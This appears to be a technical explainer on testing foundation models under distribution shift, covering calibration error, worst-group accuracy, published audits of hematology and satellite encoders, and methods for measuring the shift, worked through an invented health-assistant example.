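# Testing foundation models under distribution shift with importance-weighted calibration error and worst-group accuracy

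## Independent validation, distribution shift and the two measures

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then used for many tasks. The best-known are language models, but some match images to text. Before a model is deployed, people usually score it on held-out examples, which are questions or images with known answers that were not used in training. If those examples are drawn at random from the same pool as the training or benchmark data, this is called i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) validation. People then use the score to predict how well the model will perform in deployment.

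That forecast can be badly wrong if the work does not resemble the pool, a mismatch known as distribution shift. Broad training does not eliminate it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) argued that foundation models were a promising route to robustness, but might still fail when the world changes over time or when they have learned spurious correlations, which are clues that go with the right answer in the training data only by accident. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) found that the accuracy of two GPT-5.6 models still depended on the date of the test material, falling over the years on a citation-prediction task and rising on questions about the news.

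### Why a held-out score works

A short proof in *Statistical Machine Learning* (Lampert, 2018) justifies held-out testing. Each test answer has a loss of 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the average loss is the error rate on the test set. The test examples all come from the same distribution, P, so the expected loss on each one is the model's error rate on P. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, so the expected held-out score is also the error rate on P. The held-out score is therefore an unbiased estimate of that rate, although it may be too high or too low on any one draw of questions.

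So far this concerns only P. Extending it to future users requires that their inputs also come from P, an assumption that is easy to make without noticing. Lampert also requires that the developers chose the model independently of the test examples. A team that tests fifty versions and reports the best score violates this condition.

The score is unbiased if the examples are exchangeable, even if they are not independent. Examples are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026) note in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* that this condition is weaker than i.i.d. but still makes every example identically distributed. Cards from a shuffled deck, for instance, are exchangeable but not independent. Each card dealt changes the odds for the next, but every position in the deck has the same chance of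 holding an ace. If the validation questions and the next user's question are exchangeable, the model has the same expected loss on that question as on any of the validation questions. *WATCH* (2025), which deals with monitoring models in use, describes the condition as a data distribution that does not change over time.

Chance error remains, but it can be bounded when the examples are independent. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove in *Understanding Machine Learning* that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on m fresh examples lies within √(ln(2/δ) / 2m) of the true error rate. At 95% confidence, this bound is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 questions and 1.4 for 10,000.

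When future inputs come from a different distribution, Q, P is called the source and Q the target, as in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2020) and many other papers. Most of the proof still holds, and the held-out score is still an unbiased estimate of the error rate on P. The last step fails because the error rates on P and Q need not be equal. A bigger validation set reduces the uncertainty about the source error rate but does not change the gap between the source and target error rates.

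### The Census handwriting test

An early competition measured this failure. The US Census Bureau wanted software that could read handwritten forms, and asked NIST, the government's standards institute, to help build data for comparing systems. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) reports the results. The training disk held characters written by 2,100 Census field workers, while the test disk held characters written by 500 high-school students. According to *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025), NIST recruited the students to provide a challenging test from a new population. Thomas and colleagues recount that systems with under 1% error on validation sets from the training source did substantially worse on the official test.

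NIST then measured the gap with its own classifier. When trained on digits from 450 Census writers, the classifier misclassified 1.7% of the digits by other Census writers and 6.8% of the digits by students. When trained on digits from 450 students instead, it misclassified 3.8% of the digits by other students. So the students' digits were harder to classify even after training on students, and leaving students out of the training set raised the error further. Part of the difficulty came from the European seven with a bar through it, which was far more common among the students. Kodak, one of the entrants, added crossed sevens to its training data and cut its digit error on the test from 4.7% to 4.1%.

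NIST used different programs to cut the two sets of forms into single characters, and the older program, used on the Census forms, failed on more characters. If those characters were the hard ones, some of the measured difference between the writers comes from the programs.

*Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) traces what became of the data. LeCun, Cortes and Burges remixed them so that the training and test sets each contained writing from both Census workers and students. The result, MNIST, was a standard benchmark for more than twenty years. Similar training and test sets are convenient for comparing learning algorithms, but the remix removed the difference between the sets that would have shown a buyer how a system performs on unfamiliar writers. Wilkinson and colleagues advised buyers to test thoroughly on data from their own application.

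### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs x and correct answers y can be factored in two ways. P(x) P(y | x) is the distribution of inputs times the distribution of the correct answer given the input. P(y) P(x | y) is the frequency of each answer times the distribution of inputs given that answer. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies shifts by which of these factors changes.

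In covariate shift, only the input distribution P(x) changes, and the right answer to any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. A parked car looks darker at night, but it should still be labelled a car. Crossed sevens are a similar case, because adding a bar to a seven doesn't change which digit it is.

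In label shift, the class frequencies P(y) change, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Suppose that 60% of patients with flu, and 10% of patients without it, have both a cough and a fever. If 10% of all patients have flu, a patient with both symptoms has a 40% probability of having it. If 30% have flu, that probability rises to 72%, even though the symptoms are as common among flu patients as before. Under covariate shift, the probability of flu given the symptoms could not change. Accuracy also depends on class frequencies, so, as *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out, it can change when the classifier has not.

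Concept shift is a change in the correct answer to the same input. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of asking which team Messi plays for. A model trained before 2023 may still favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami. An old test set would mark that answer as correct, so this kind of shift is hard to detect with old labels. Some papers reserve the term for cases where P(x) stays fixed, while others use it whenever P(y | x) changes. The wider sense is more useful here because, in practice, the inputs usually change along with the answers.

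Distribution shift can also change the proportions of groups in the data while each group stays the same inside. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) writes the source as a mixture of groups with shares α and the target as a mixture of the same groups with shares β. For example, a speech recogniser that moves from a city office to a rural helpline may encounter the same accents in different proportions. This kind of shift overlaps with those above, since it is label shift if the groups are the classes and covariate shift if the input determines the group.

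Temporal drift is change in the inputs, the right answers or both over time. *Drift Happens* (2026) divides it into covariate, label and concept change, and notes that these seldom occur alone. On a tax helpline, for example, a new form brings many new questions each year, while the thresholds in last year's answers go out of date.

### Calibration and worst-group accuracy

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and it takes no account of how sure the model was. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. The idea comes from weather forecasting, as Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel recount, and the test is the same for rain as for anything else: of 100 events that a forecaster gives an 80% chance, about 80 should happen. For a model that gives each answer with a confidence, perfect calibration means that

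P(answer is right | confidence = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1.

A language model's confidence can be measured as the probability it assigns to the words of its answer, or as a percentage it writes when asked. The two can differ, so testers should report which one they used with any calibration figure.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the comparison into one number. Sort the n answers into bins by confidence, for instance 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on. For each bin m, count the answers (n_m), and work out their accuracy (acc_m) and their average confidence (conf_m). Then, in the form that Wang and colleagues use,

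ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|, summed over the bins.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 50% confidence. In the first bin 48 answers are right, which is 80%, and in the second 22 are right, which is 55%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. Overall, average confidence is 74% and accuracy is 70%, a gap of only 4 points, because underconfidence in the second bin partly cancels overconfidence in the first. ECE avoids this cancellation by taking the absolute value of the gap in each bin before averaging. The weighted form of ECE keeps the same bins and counts each example according to how common its kind is in the target.

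A model with a low ECE can still be of little use. For example, a forecaster who predicts the long-run frequency of rain every morning is calibrated but gives little help to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. ECE also depends on where the analyst sets the bin boundaries, and Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) warn in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* that this leaves room to fudge results, on purpose or by accident. Their version of ECE weights each bin by its width instead of its share of the examples, so values from the two formulas are not comparable.

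Worst-group accuracy is simpler. Draw up a list of groups of inputs or users, compute the accuracy acc_g on each group g, and take the lowest:

worst-group accuracy = min acc_g, over all groups g on the list.

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason, credited to Sagawa and colleagues, for using the lowest group accuracy. Accuracy on any mix of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them, and it equals the lowest when the mix consists entirely of the worst group. Worst-group accuracy is therefore the accuracy under the least favourable mix of the listed groups, which is useful to know when the future mix is unknown. This lower bound is no longer guaranteed if the inputs or answers within a group change, or if users come from a group that is not on the list.

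Users can learn from calibration error whether answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Worst-group accuracy shows a deployer how often the model is right for the group on which it is least accurate.

### An invented example

The calculations from here on use an invented case. A health service runs an assistant that answers patients' questions, and its developers validate it on 1,000 labelled questions in three groups. Once the assistant is in use, the proportions of the three groups change.

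| Group | Validation questions | Right | Accuracy | Share in validation | Share in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: routine questions | 800 | 760 | 95% | 80% | 40% |
| B: long multi-part questions | 150 | 120 | 80% | 15% | 30% |
| C: questions by second-language writers | 50 | 30 | 60% | 5% | 30% |

The assistant gets 910 of the 1,000 questions right, so its average accuracy is 91%. Assume that within each group the deployment questions are like the validation questions and that the right answers have not changed. Accuracy in deployment is then

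0.40 × 95% + 0.30 × 80% + 0.30 × 60% = 38% + 24% + 18% = 80%.

The model and its accuracy on every group are unchanged, yet its error rate has more than doubled, from 9% to 20%. The margin of 4.3 points for 1,000 questions does not account for this change. It puts accuracy between 86.7% and 95.3%, which is a sound estimate for the source but well above the 80% accuracy on the target.

Group C's share of the wrong answers also rises, from 20 of 90 in validation (22%) to 12 of every 20 in deployment (60%). Its questions are six times as common in deployment as in the validation set (30% against 5%), so their importance weight is 6. Worst-group accuracy is 60% under both mixes because it does not depend on the groups' shares. It is based on only 50 questions, so it is the least certain accuracy in the table.

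## How far an ordinary validation score overstates accuracy and calibration

The invented assistant loses accuracy only because the mix of questions changes. Real models often get worse within the groups too. With α_g and β_g again as group g's shares of the source and the target, let acc_g(P) and acc_g(Q) be the model's accuracy on that group in each. The change in overall accuracy is then

acc(Q) − acc(P) = Σ (β_g − α_g) × acc_g(P) + Σ β_g × [acc_g(Q) − acc_g(P)].

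The first sum is the effect of the new mix. For the assistant, it is −38 + 12 + 15 = −11 points. The second sum is the effect of changes within the groups, which the example sets to zero. A tester who knows the new mix can calculate the first sum from the old labels alone, but not the second. Importance weights extend the first calculation to finer differences between inputs.

### Harder inputs and shortcuts

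The mix of examples can change in ways that group labels don't capture. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) gave every test image a confusion score, calculated from the probabilities that models assign to each class. Shifted test sets had higher average scores than the original test set, and error rates rose with the score, so the paper identified the increase in confusing images as a major source of lost accuracy. Because the score comes from models, it shows where errors occur better than it explains why. Users of a language model can cause the same kind of shift by writing longer or vaguer prompts than those in the benchmark.

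Accuracy within a group can fall because the model relies on a spurious correlation, or shortcut, that does not hold in the target. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had circled the lesions they thought cancerous, and the marks were visible in the photographs.

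A hypothetical example shows why validation misses this. Suppose that half the photographs show cancer, and that there is ink on 90% of the cancerous lesions and 5% of the harmless ones. A classifier that relies only on ink is right on 90% of the cancerous lesions and 95% of the harmless ones, or 92.5% overall. Held-out photographs from the same clinics have the same ink on them, so the validation score is also about 92.5%. In a clinic where the photographs are taken before any doctor has marked the skin, the classifier calls every lesion harmless, so it misses every cancer and its accuracy drops to 50%.

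Better training on the same photographs might not help, because a doctor's ink mark may reflect things the photograph doesn't show, such as the patient's history. The most accurate possible classifier for the source distribution would then partly rely on the ink.

### Models that tie on validation

D'Amour and colleagues found that two models trained in the same way often fail in different ways, so shortcuts like this are not the whole problem. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out source data but behave differently elsewhere. Incidental choices, rather than the source data, determine which of these models training produces. One such choice is the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

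In one study, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet's labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. Validation accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points between copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's validation accuracy did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated images.

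Most of the drop, about 56 points, was common to all the copies. Underspecification explains the much smaller differences between them, which nobody could have predicted from validation.

Broad pretraining did not remove the differences between copies. The team also fine-tuned a larger model, pretrained on a separate image collection, JFT-300M, on ImageNet 30 times. Accuracy was higher everywhere, at 86.2% on validation images and 46.2% on images with drastically altered contrast. The standard deviations were 0.09 and 1.9 points, so accuracy again varied about twenty times as much between copies on the corrupted images.

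Models' calibration can also diverge on new data. In another experiment, ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in their random starting point for fine-tuning. Two of them had nearly identical calibration curves on each of the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different curves on a fifth, new type. The exact curves are uncertain because there were only 287 images from the new camera, but the ten models also varied more in how well they separated diseased from healthy eyes on those images than on the standard test set.

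The result of a test under distribution shift therefore applies only to the set of weights tested. If a team fine-tunes its model again, it has to repeat the test even if the validation score is the same.

### Confidence fitted on source data

Developers often adjust a model's confidence after training. The usual method, temperature scaling, uses one number. A classifier first gives each possible answer k a raw score z_k, and then converts the scores to probabilities:

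p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

With two answers scored 2 and 0, raising the temperature T from 1 to 2 lowers the first answer's probability from 88% to 73%. The order of the answers does not change, so accuracy stays the same. Developers choose the T that maximizes the average log probability of the correct answers on held-out source examples.

The chosen T corrects the model's overconfidence on the source but contains no information about the target. If the invented assistant gave every answer a confidence of 91%, its calibration error on the validation questions would be zero, and the developers would have nothing to correct. In deployment, where 80% of its answers are right, the error would be 11 points.

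In an early large-scale study, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) found that temperature scaling worked on i.i.d. test data but left large calibration errors as they distorted the inputs more. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks held up best, though its calibration also got worse.

### Blood cells under other microscopes

Two audits from 2026 measured these failures in foundation models. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tested 15 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Some had been trained on blood cells, some on tissue slides and some on general images. They froze each encoder's weights and trained a simple classifier on its output to recognise five types of white blood cell.

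The source collection contained 10,298 images from one model of scanner. The classifiers were trained on 70% of them and given an ordinary validation test on the other 30%. They were then tested, without further training, on cells from three other collections, which were made with different equipment.

The measure was macro-F1. For each cell type, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cells given that label that really are of that type) and recall (the share of cells of that type that the classifier finds). Macro-F1 averages this over the types, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. These are the scores of four of the encoders:

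| Encoder | Learned from | Source | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DinoBloom-L | blood cells | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
| RedDino | blood cells | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| DINOv2-S | general images | 0.988 | 0.505 | 0.634 | 0.248 |
| CLIP-B/16 | images with text | 0.981 | 0.387 | 0.386 | 0.337 |

All 15 encoders scored between 0.98 and 0.997 on the source. Sharma and Tapadiva report drops of 34 to 72% on the other collections. The individual scores in their leaderboard give a slightly wider range, from 29% for RedDino on MLL23 to 75% for DINOv2-S on Raabin. Even the smallest of these drops would seriously surprise a laboratory that had bought the software because it scored above 0.98.

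The encoders' ranking also changed. DinoBloom-L ranked first on the source and on Matek, fifth on Raabin, and 10th of 15 on MLL23. It did better on MLL23 with images at the larger size it was built for, but RedDino and a smaller DinoBloom stayed ahead. When the researchers used each of the four collections in turn as the source, the best encoder on the source lost its lead in 8 of the 12 source-target pairings.

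Some errors were far worse than the averages suggest. On data from outside the source domain, the classifier recognised only 16 to 20% of lymphocytes with the two larger DinoBloom encoders, and mistook others for neutrophils, another type of white cell. It recognised 82% with DINOv2-B, an encoder trained on general images.

Calibration error averaged 0.004 on the source and 0.35 on the other collections. A temperature fitted on the source reduced the 0.35 only to 0.32, because the classifiers were already calibrated there and the best temperature was close to 1. Fitting this single parameter on labelled target images instead reduced the error to 0.07.

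DinoBloom's pretraining included all three target collections, so its results cannot tell us how it would perform on images outside its pretraining data. Still, they show that pretraining on a laboratory's images does not guarantee good performance on them. Because patient identifiers were often missing, the researchers split the source data by image, so cells from one patient could be in both the training and validation sets. The source scores may therefore overstate performance on new patients, even with the same scanner.

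### Satellite images with clouds, noise and blur

The blood-cell collections differ in several ways at once, including stain, equipment and preparation, whereas Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) changed one thing at a time in *Beyond Accuracy*. They trained a simple classifier on each of 16 frozen encoders, eight of them pretrained on satellite or aerial images, for four image-classification datasets. They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity. The underlying images and the mix of classes stayed the same, so the whole loss came from worse performance on the same scenes.

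The averages over the 16 encoders at the third grade were as follows, with the calibration errors worked out from the results for each encoder:

| Test images | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 84% | 0.04 |
| Motion blur | 66% | 0.13 |
| Cloud | 34% | 0.35 |
| Sensor noise | 15% | 0.59 |

Nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence, so average confidence was roughly accuracy plus ECE, or about 79% for blur, 69% for cloud and 74% for noise. The models' average confidence was slightly lower on noisy images than on clean ones, but they got 85% of the noisy images wrong.

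Pretraining on satellite images did not help. On unaltered images, the satellite and general encoders had similar accuracy (84.7% and 83.9%) and calibration error (0.034 and 0.038). Under grade-3 cloud, calibration error rose to 0.40 for the satellite encoders and 0.24 for the general ones. The satellite encoders were worse under every corruption at every grade.

Lehmann and colleagues suggest a reason. The satellite encoders' output changed less when cloud or noise covered the image, so the classifier on top received little indication of the problem. The evidence is a correlation across encoders, and Panopticon is an exception, since its output changed little yet it was the least prone to confident errors. The two groups of encoders also differ in architecture and size.

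The usual remedies did little. Temperature scaling left the satellite encoders' error under cloud at 0.40, and averaging five classifiers helped somewhat. Replacing the classifier with a Gaussian process, a method that estimates its own uncertainty, roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. The team also let the models withhold their least confident 10% of answers. This raised the accuracy of the remaining answers on clean images, but the benefit shrank towards zero as severity increased, because so many of the wrong answers had high confidence.

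These figures come from simulated damage, and the severe grades are extreme. At the fifth grade, cloud covers the whole image, so the right answer may no longer be recoverable, and low accuracy is weak evidence of a flaw in the model. High confidence is still a flaw, because a blank white image gives no basis for it.

In *EarthShift*, Doerksen and Kerner (2026) tested eight geospatial models on 11 tasks under real distribution shifts, using paired datasets from different places, periods, sensors and other sources. The models did around 20% worse on the shifted data (the first version of the paper gave 15 to 20%), whatever their architecture, size or training method. Models pretrained on general images and models trained from scratch for the task were about as robust as the geospatial models. Like most papers in the field, *EarthShift* measures accuracy but not calibration. Lehmann and colleagues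 reviewed 152 papers on geospatial models and found no calibration metric in any of them.

A drop of 20% is much smaller than the drops caused by cloud or a new microscope. Because the loss depends on the model and the shift, no standard correction applies to a validation score. Measuring the loss requires a test on the deployment inputs or something close to them.

### Accuracy on the line

The best evidence for ordinary validation comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and measured each one's accuracy on source and shifted test sets. For many pairs of test sets, a plot of one accuracy against the other was close to a straight line, so models that did better on the source set also did better on the shifted set. For 219 models trained on ImageNet and tested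 on a later re-creation of its test set, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. For satellite images from later years, scored by accuracy on the worst region, it accounted for 98.4%.

The line is straightest after a probit transform, Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The transform stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, so the gap between 98 and 99% becomes larger than the gap between 50 and 51%.

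Miller and colleagues also proved that such a line appears in a simple setting. Let the inputs of each of two classes form a Gaussian cloud. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and their spread by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier in many dimensions,

Φ⁻¹(acc(Q)) ≈ (α / γ) × Φ⁻¹(acc(P)).

If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy on the source gets 87.5% on the target, and one with 99% gets 94.8%. The better classifier stays ahead, but the first classifier's error rate rises from 5% to 12.5%, and the second's rises from 1% to 5.2%.

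The real lines also lie off the diagonal where source and target accuracy are equal, so a source score can indicate which model to prefer while overstating how accurate it will be on the target. Forecasting target accuracy from the score requires the slope and position of the line. These differ between targets, and fitting them directly requires the accuracies of several models on labelled target examples.

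Part of the gap comes from training on the source and part from harder target inputs. To separate the two, Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures, and on a re-creation of it. These classifiers had never trained on CIFAR-10, so training gave them no advantage on the original. Their accuracy dropped less on the re-creation than that of models trained on CIFAR-10, but it still dropped, which suggests that the new pictures were also somewhat harder for current methods.

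Validation accuracy sometimes fails even to rank models correctly under shift. Models with 95% accuracy on breast tissue slides from the source data scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Adding noise independently to each pixel of CIFAR-10 images also weakened the linear relationship between source and shifted accuracy. The line explained 44% of the variation, compared with 93% when the noise had the same covariance as the images. The proof also requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier, so someone who chose the shift with knowledge of the model could break the relationship.

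This trend is compatible with the result for the 50 copies of ResNet-50, whose validation scores did not predict performance under a shift. Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models that were practically equal. A trend can be strong over the whole range of scores and useless within a narrow band of it. The blood-cell encoders are also in a narrow band, with source scores between 0.98 and 0.997. A buyer can reasonably prefer a model with 90% validation accuracy to one with 70%, but a lead of half a point is weak evidence about performance under a shift.

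There is little evidence that ordinary validation scores predict even the ranking of models by calibration under shift. Miller and colleagues did not measure calibration, but Lehmann and colleagues did, and they compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. Between clean images and images with cloud at the third severity level, τ was 0.39 for the ranking of encoders by accuracy and 0.07 for the ranking by calibration error. Both values are imprecise because there were only 16 encoders, but agreement fell as severity increased for all three corruptions.

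The line relating source accuracy to target accuracy can even slope downward. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produced this by mislabelling part of the training data when the images also contained irrelevant features. Models that did better on the source also did better on the target when few labels were wrong, but did worse when many were. On satellite images, the line sloped upward again if training stopped before the models had fitted all the wrong labels.

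### Searching for subsets where the order reverses

Across models, a strong positive correlation between validation accuracy and accuracy on a whole test set can hide a negative correlation in part of that set. Suppose a target test set has 1,000 examples. Model X gets 90% of the first 700 right and 50% of the other 300, for a total of 78%. Model Y gets 75% and 65%, for a total of 72%. Model X is more accurate overall but less accurate for the people those 300 examples come from.

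*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for looking for such subsets. It starts with hundreds or thousands of models trained on the same source. For each model, the researchers record its accuracy on held-out source data and which target examples it got right. They then fix a subset size S and search for the S target examples on which source and target accuracy have the lowest correlation across the models.

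There are far too many subsets to try them all. OODSelect therefore gives each example a weight s_j between 0 and 1 in place of a yes or no, and minimises

correlation(source accuracy, weighted target accuracy) + λ × (S − Σ s_j)².

The second term keeps the sum of the weights close to S. Since both terms change smoothly with the weights, the computer can use gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks. It repeatedly makes the small adjustment that lowers the total of the two terms fastest. Most weights end up near 0 or 1. The researchers then recalculate the correlation with models not used in the search.

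They counted a subset as reversed if its correlation was below −0.3. The largest they found were:

| Test set | Examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in four photo collections | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
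| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in four artistic styles | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Only the X-rays exceed half. There the correlation was 0.86 over the full set and −0.60 in the subset.

The obvious objection is that the researchers went looking for this result. For almost any two models, the weaker one gets some examples right that the stronger one gets wrong, and their order reverses on that subset. Finding such a subset therefore proves nothing about spurious correlations.

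Testing on separate models addresses much of this concern, because a subset that only captured the accidental errors of the first batch of models would not reverse the ranking of a fresh batch. The reversal also held, though more weakly, when the fresh models came from different architecture families. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most often misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so general difficulty does not explain the reversal.

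The search held out models but not examples, so it does not show that the next 10,000 X-rays contain a similar subset. Wrong labels could also produce some of the effect, because a more accurate model will disagree with them more often. The shares in the table can overstate how many examples produce the effect, because adding examples that every model gets right raises every model's accuracy on a subset without changing the models' order. The 77% therefore does not mean that better models do worse on 77% of X-rays.

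The result also applies less broadly to foundation models than it may seem. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested image-text models without training them on the task, the correlation on the selected subsets was always positive, ranging from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against taking this as evidence of robustness, since the pretraining data may have included both source and target images, or neither.

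Subsets selected after the fact are fair evidence against the claim that a strong overall line makes harmful shortcuts rare, but poor evidence about how often a deployed model will meet similar inputs. To estimate that frequency, testers would need to describe the subset, then check the unchanged description on new examples. Most of the datasets lack the records to do this. The X-ray dataset has them, but a category of pleural abnormality (a problem in the lining of the lungs) was present in 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set, a difference too small for a hospital to use to recognise the patients at risk.

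## Describing the deployment inputs and measuring the shift

Most of the datasets that Salaudeen and colleagues searched lacked the records needed to describe a vulnerable subset. A team that runs its own model can avoid this problem by deciding early what to record. It should start by defining the target in writing, including which users, product and period it covers and whether the unit is a message, a conversation or a person.

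The sampling unit matters because a few people often send a large share of the messages. Suppose that 10 of an assistant's 100 users send 50 messages each and the other 90 send two each. The heavy users write 500 of the 680 messages, or 74%. A random sample of messages represents the workload, while a random sample of users represents what a typical person asks, and the model's accuracy may differ between the two samples.

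Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, sampled the 2024 logs of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in two ways. They drew about 1,000 conversations from each day between April and September, and, to get enough heavy users to study, about 250 users for each number of active days, from one to 50 or more. A sample like the second has to be reweighted to match the real share of users at each activity level before it can represent the target.

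Over those six months, simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of conversations and text generation rose from 6% to 12%. Individual users changed much less, and most of the change came from new users, whose habits differed from those of earlier users. A sample from the launch month can therefore go out of date even if no existing user changes their habits.

### What to record, and what privacy allows

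A useful record of each sampled input gives the date, user segment, language, region, length and product surface (the app, website or phone line it came through). It should also give software versions. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that drift can come from the model, its retrieval system, its tools or its refusal policy as well as from the prompts.

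Sometimes testers are not allowed to read the inputs. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system for this case. After each session, a language model inside the protected environment fills in a form with 21 fields, such as the user's intent, tone and subject, though four of the fields, including length and language, don't need a language model. Only the form leaves the environment, and testers compare how often each field's values occur in production and in the test set.

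For two sets of shares P and Q with average M = (P + Q) / 2, the comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon distance,

d = √( [KL(P‖M) + KL(Q‖M)] / (2 ln 2) ), where KL(P‖M) = Σ p ln(p / m).

The distance d is 0 for identical shares and 1 for sets with no values in common. To make d easier to interpret, the team divides it by its average over random shuffles of the test set's shares among the values. The alignment score is one minus this ratio, or zero if the result is negative. With group as the only field, the invented assistant has a distance of 0.373 and a shuffled average of 0.428, so its alignment score is 0.13.

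Microsoft's hand-made test set for creating spreadsheets had an overall alignment of 0.284 with a week of production traffic. A synthetic set, generated to match the forms of production requests, reached 0.917, partly because the generator was fitted to the same fields that the alignment score compares. The product's accuracy grade was 4.29 out of 5 on the hand-made set and 3.71 on the synthetic one. This suggests that the shift lowers accuracy, but the difference is not an exact measure of the effect, because synthetic requests may be harder or easier than real ones with the same form.

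Removing names does not make a log anonymous. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) published the *WildChat* conversations with users' consent, after removing personal details and hashing the IP addresses (replacing each with a code). They warn that someone could still use the codes and browser details to link one person's conversations. A rare combination of region, language and date could also make such links possible. Hicke and Tomlinson reported only figures that pooled more than 200 users.

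### Before there are any logs

Before launch, a small pilot can supply real inputs, but its volunteers may differ from later users, as Copilot's early users did. Testers can also state an expected mix based on outside figures. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) used US census statistics to set the target mix of people rating a system's answers, because the raters in an existing dataset did not represent the population. The health service in the invented example could use its patient register to estimate how many questions will come from second-language writers.

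If the estimate is uncertain, developers can calculate the result for several candidate mixes. With the assistant's accuracies of 95%, 80% and 60% on groups A, B and C, these would be:

| Share of A / B / C | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 80 / 15 / 5 (validation) | 91% |
| 60 / 25 / 15 | 86% |
| 40 / 30 / 30 | 80% |
| 20 / 30 / 50 | 73% |

If the service needs 85% accuracy, its team can see before launch that the last two mixes would be a problem. Once real logs exist, they should replace the guessed mixes.

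### Training a classifier to tell source from target

A direct way to measure shift is to train a classifier to guess whether an input came from the source or the target set. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes a version in which the tester labels source inputs 0 and an equal number of target inputs 1, shuffles them, and trains the classifier on one part. If the distributions are identical, the classifier's accuracy on the held-out inputs should be close to 50%. With 1,000 held-out inputs, the standard deviation of that accuracy is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level.

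AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a convenient alternative to accuracy. It is the probability that the classifier gives a random target input a higher score than a random source input, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means the classifier cannot distinguish source inputs from target inputs, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

For the invented assistant, a classifier that saw only the group would rank C above B and B above A. A target question from group A ties with the 80% of source questions in A, so it outranks a source question with probability 0.4. The corresponding figures for B and C are 0.875 and 0.975, which gives

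AUC = 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.875 + 0.30 × 0.975 = 0.715.

The two sets overlap heavily, yet the assistant's error rate is more than twice as high on the target.

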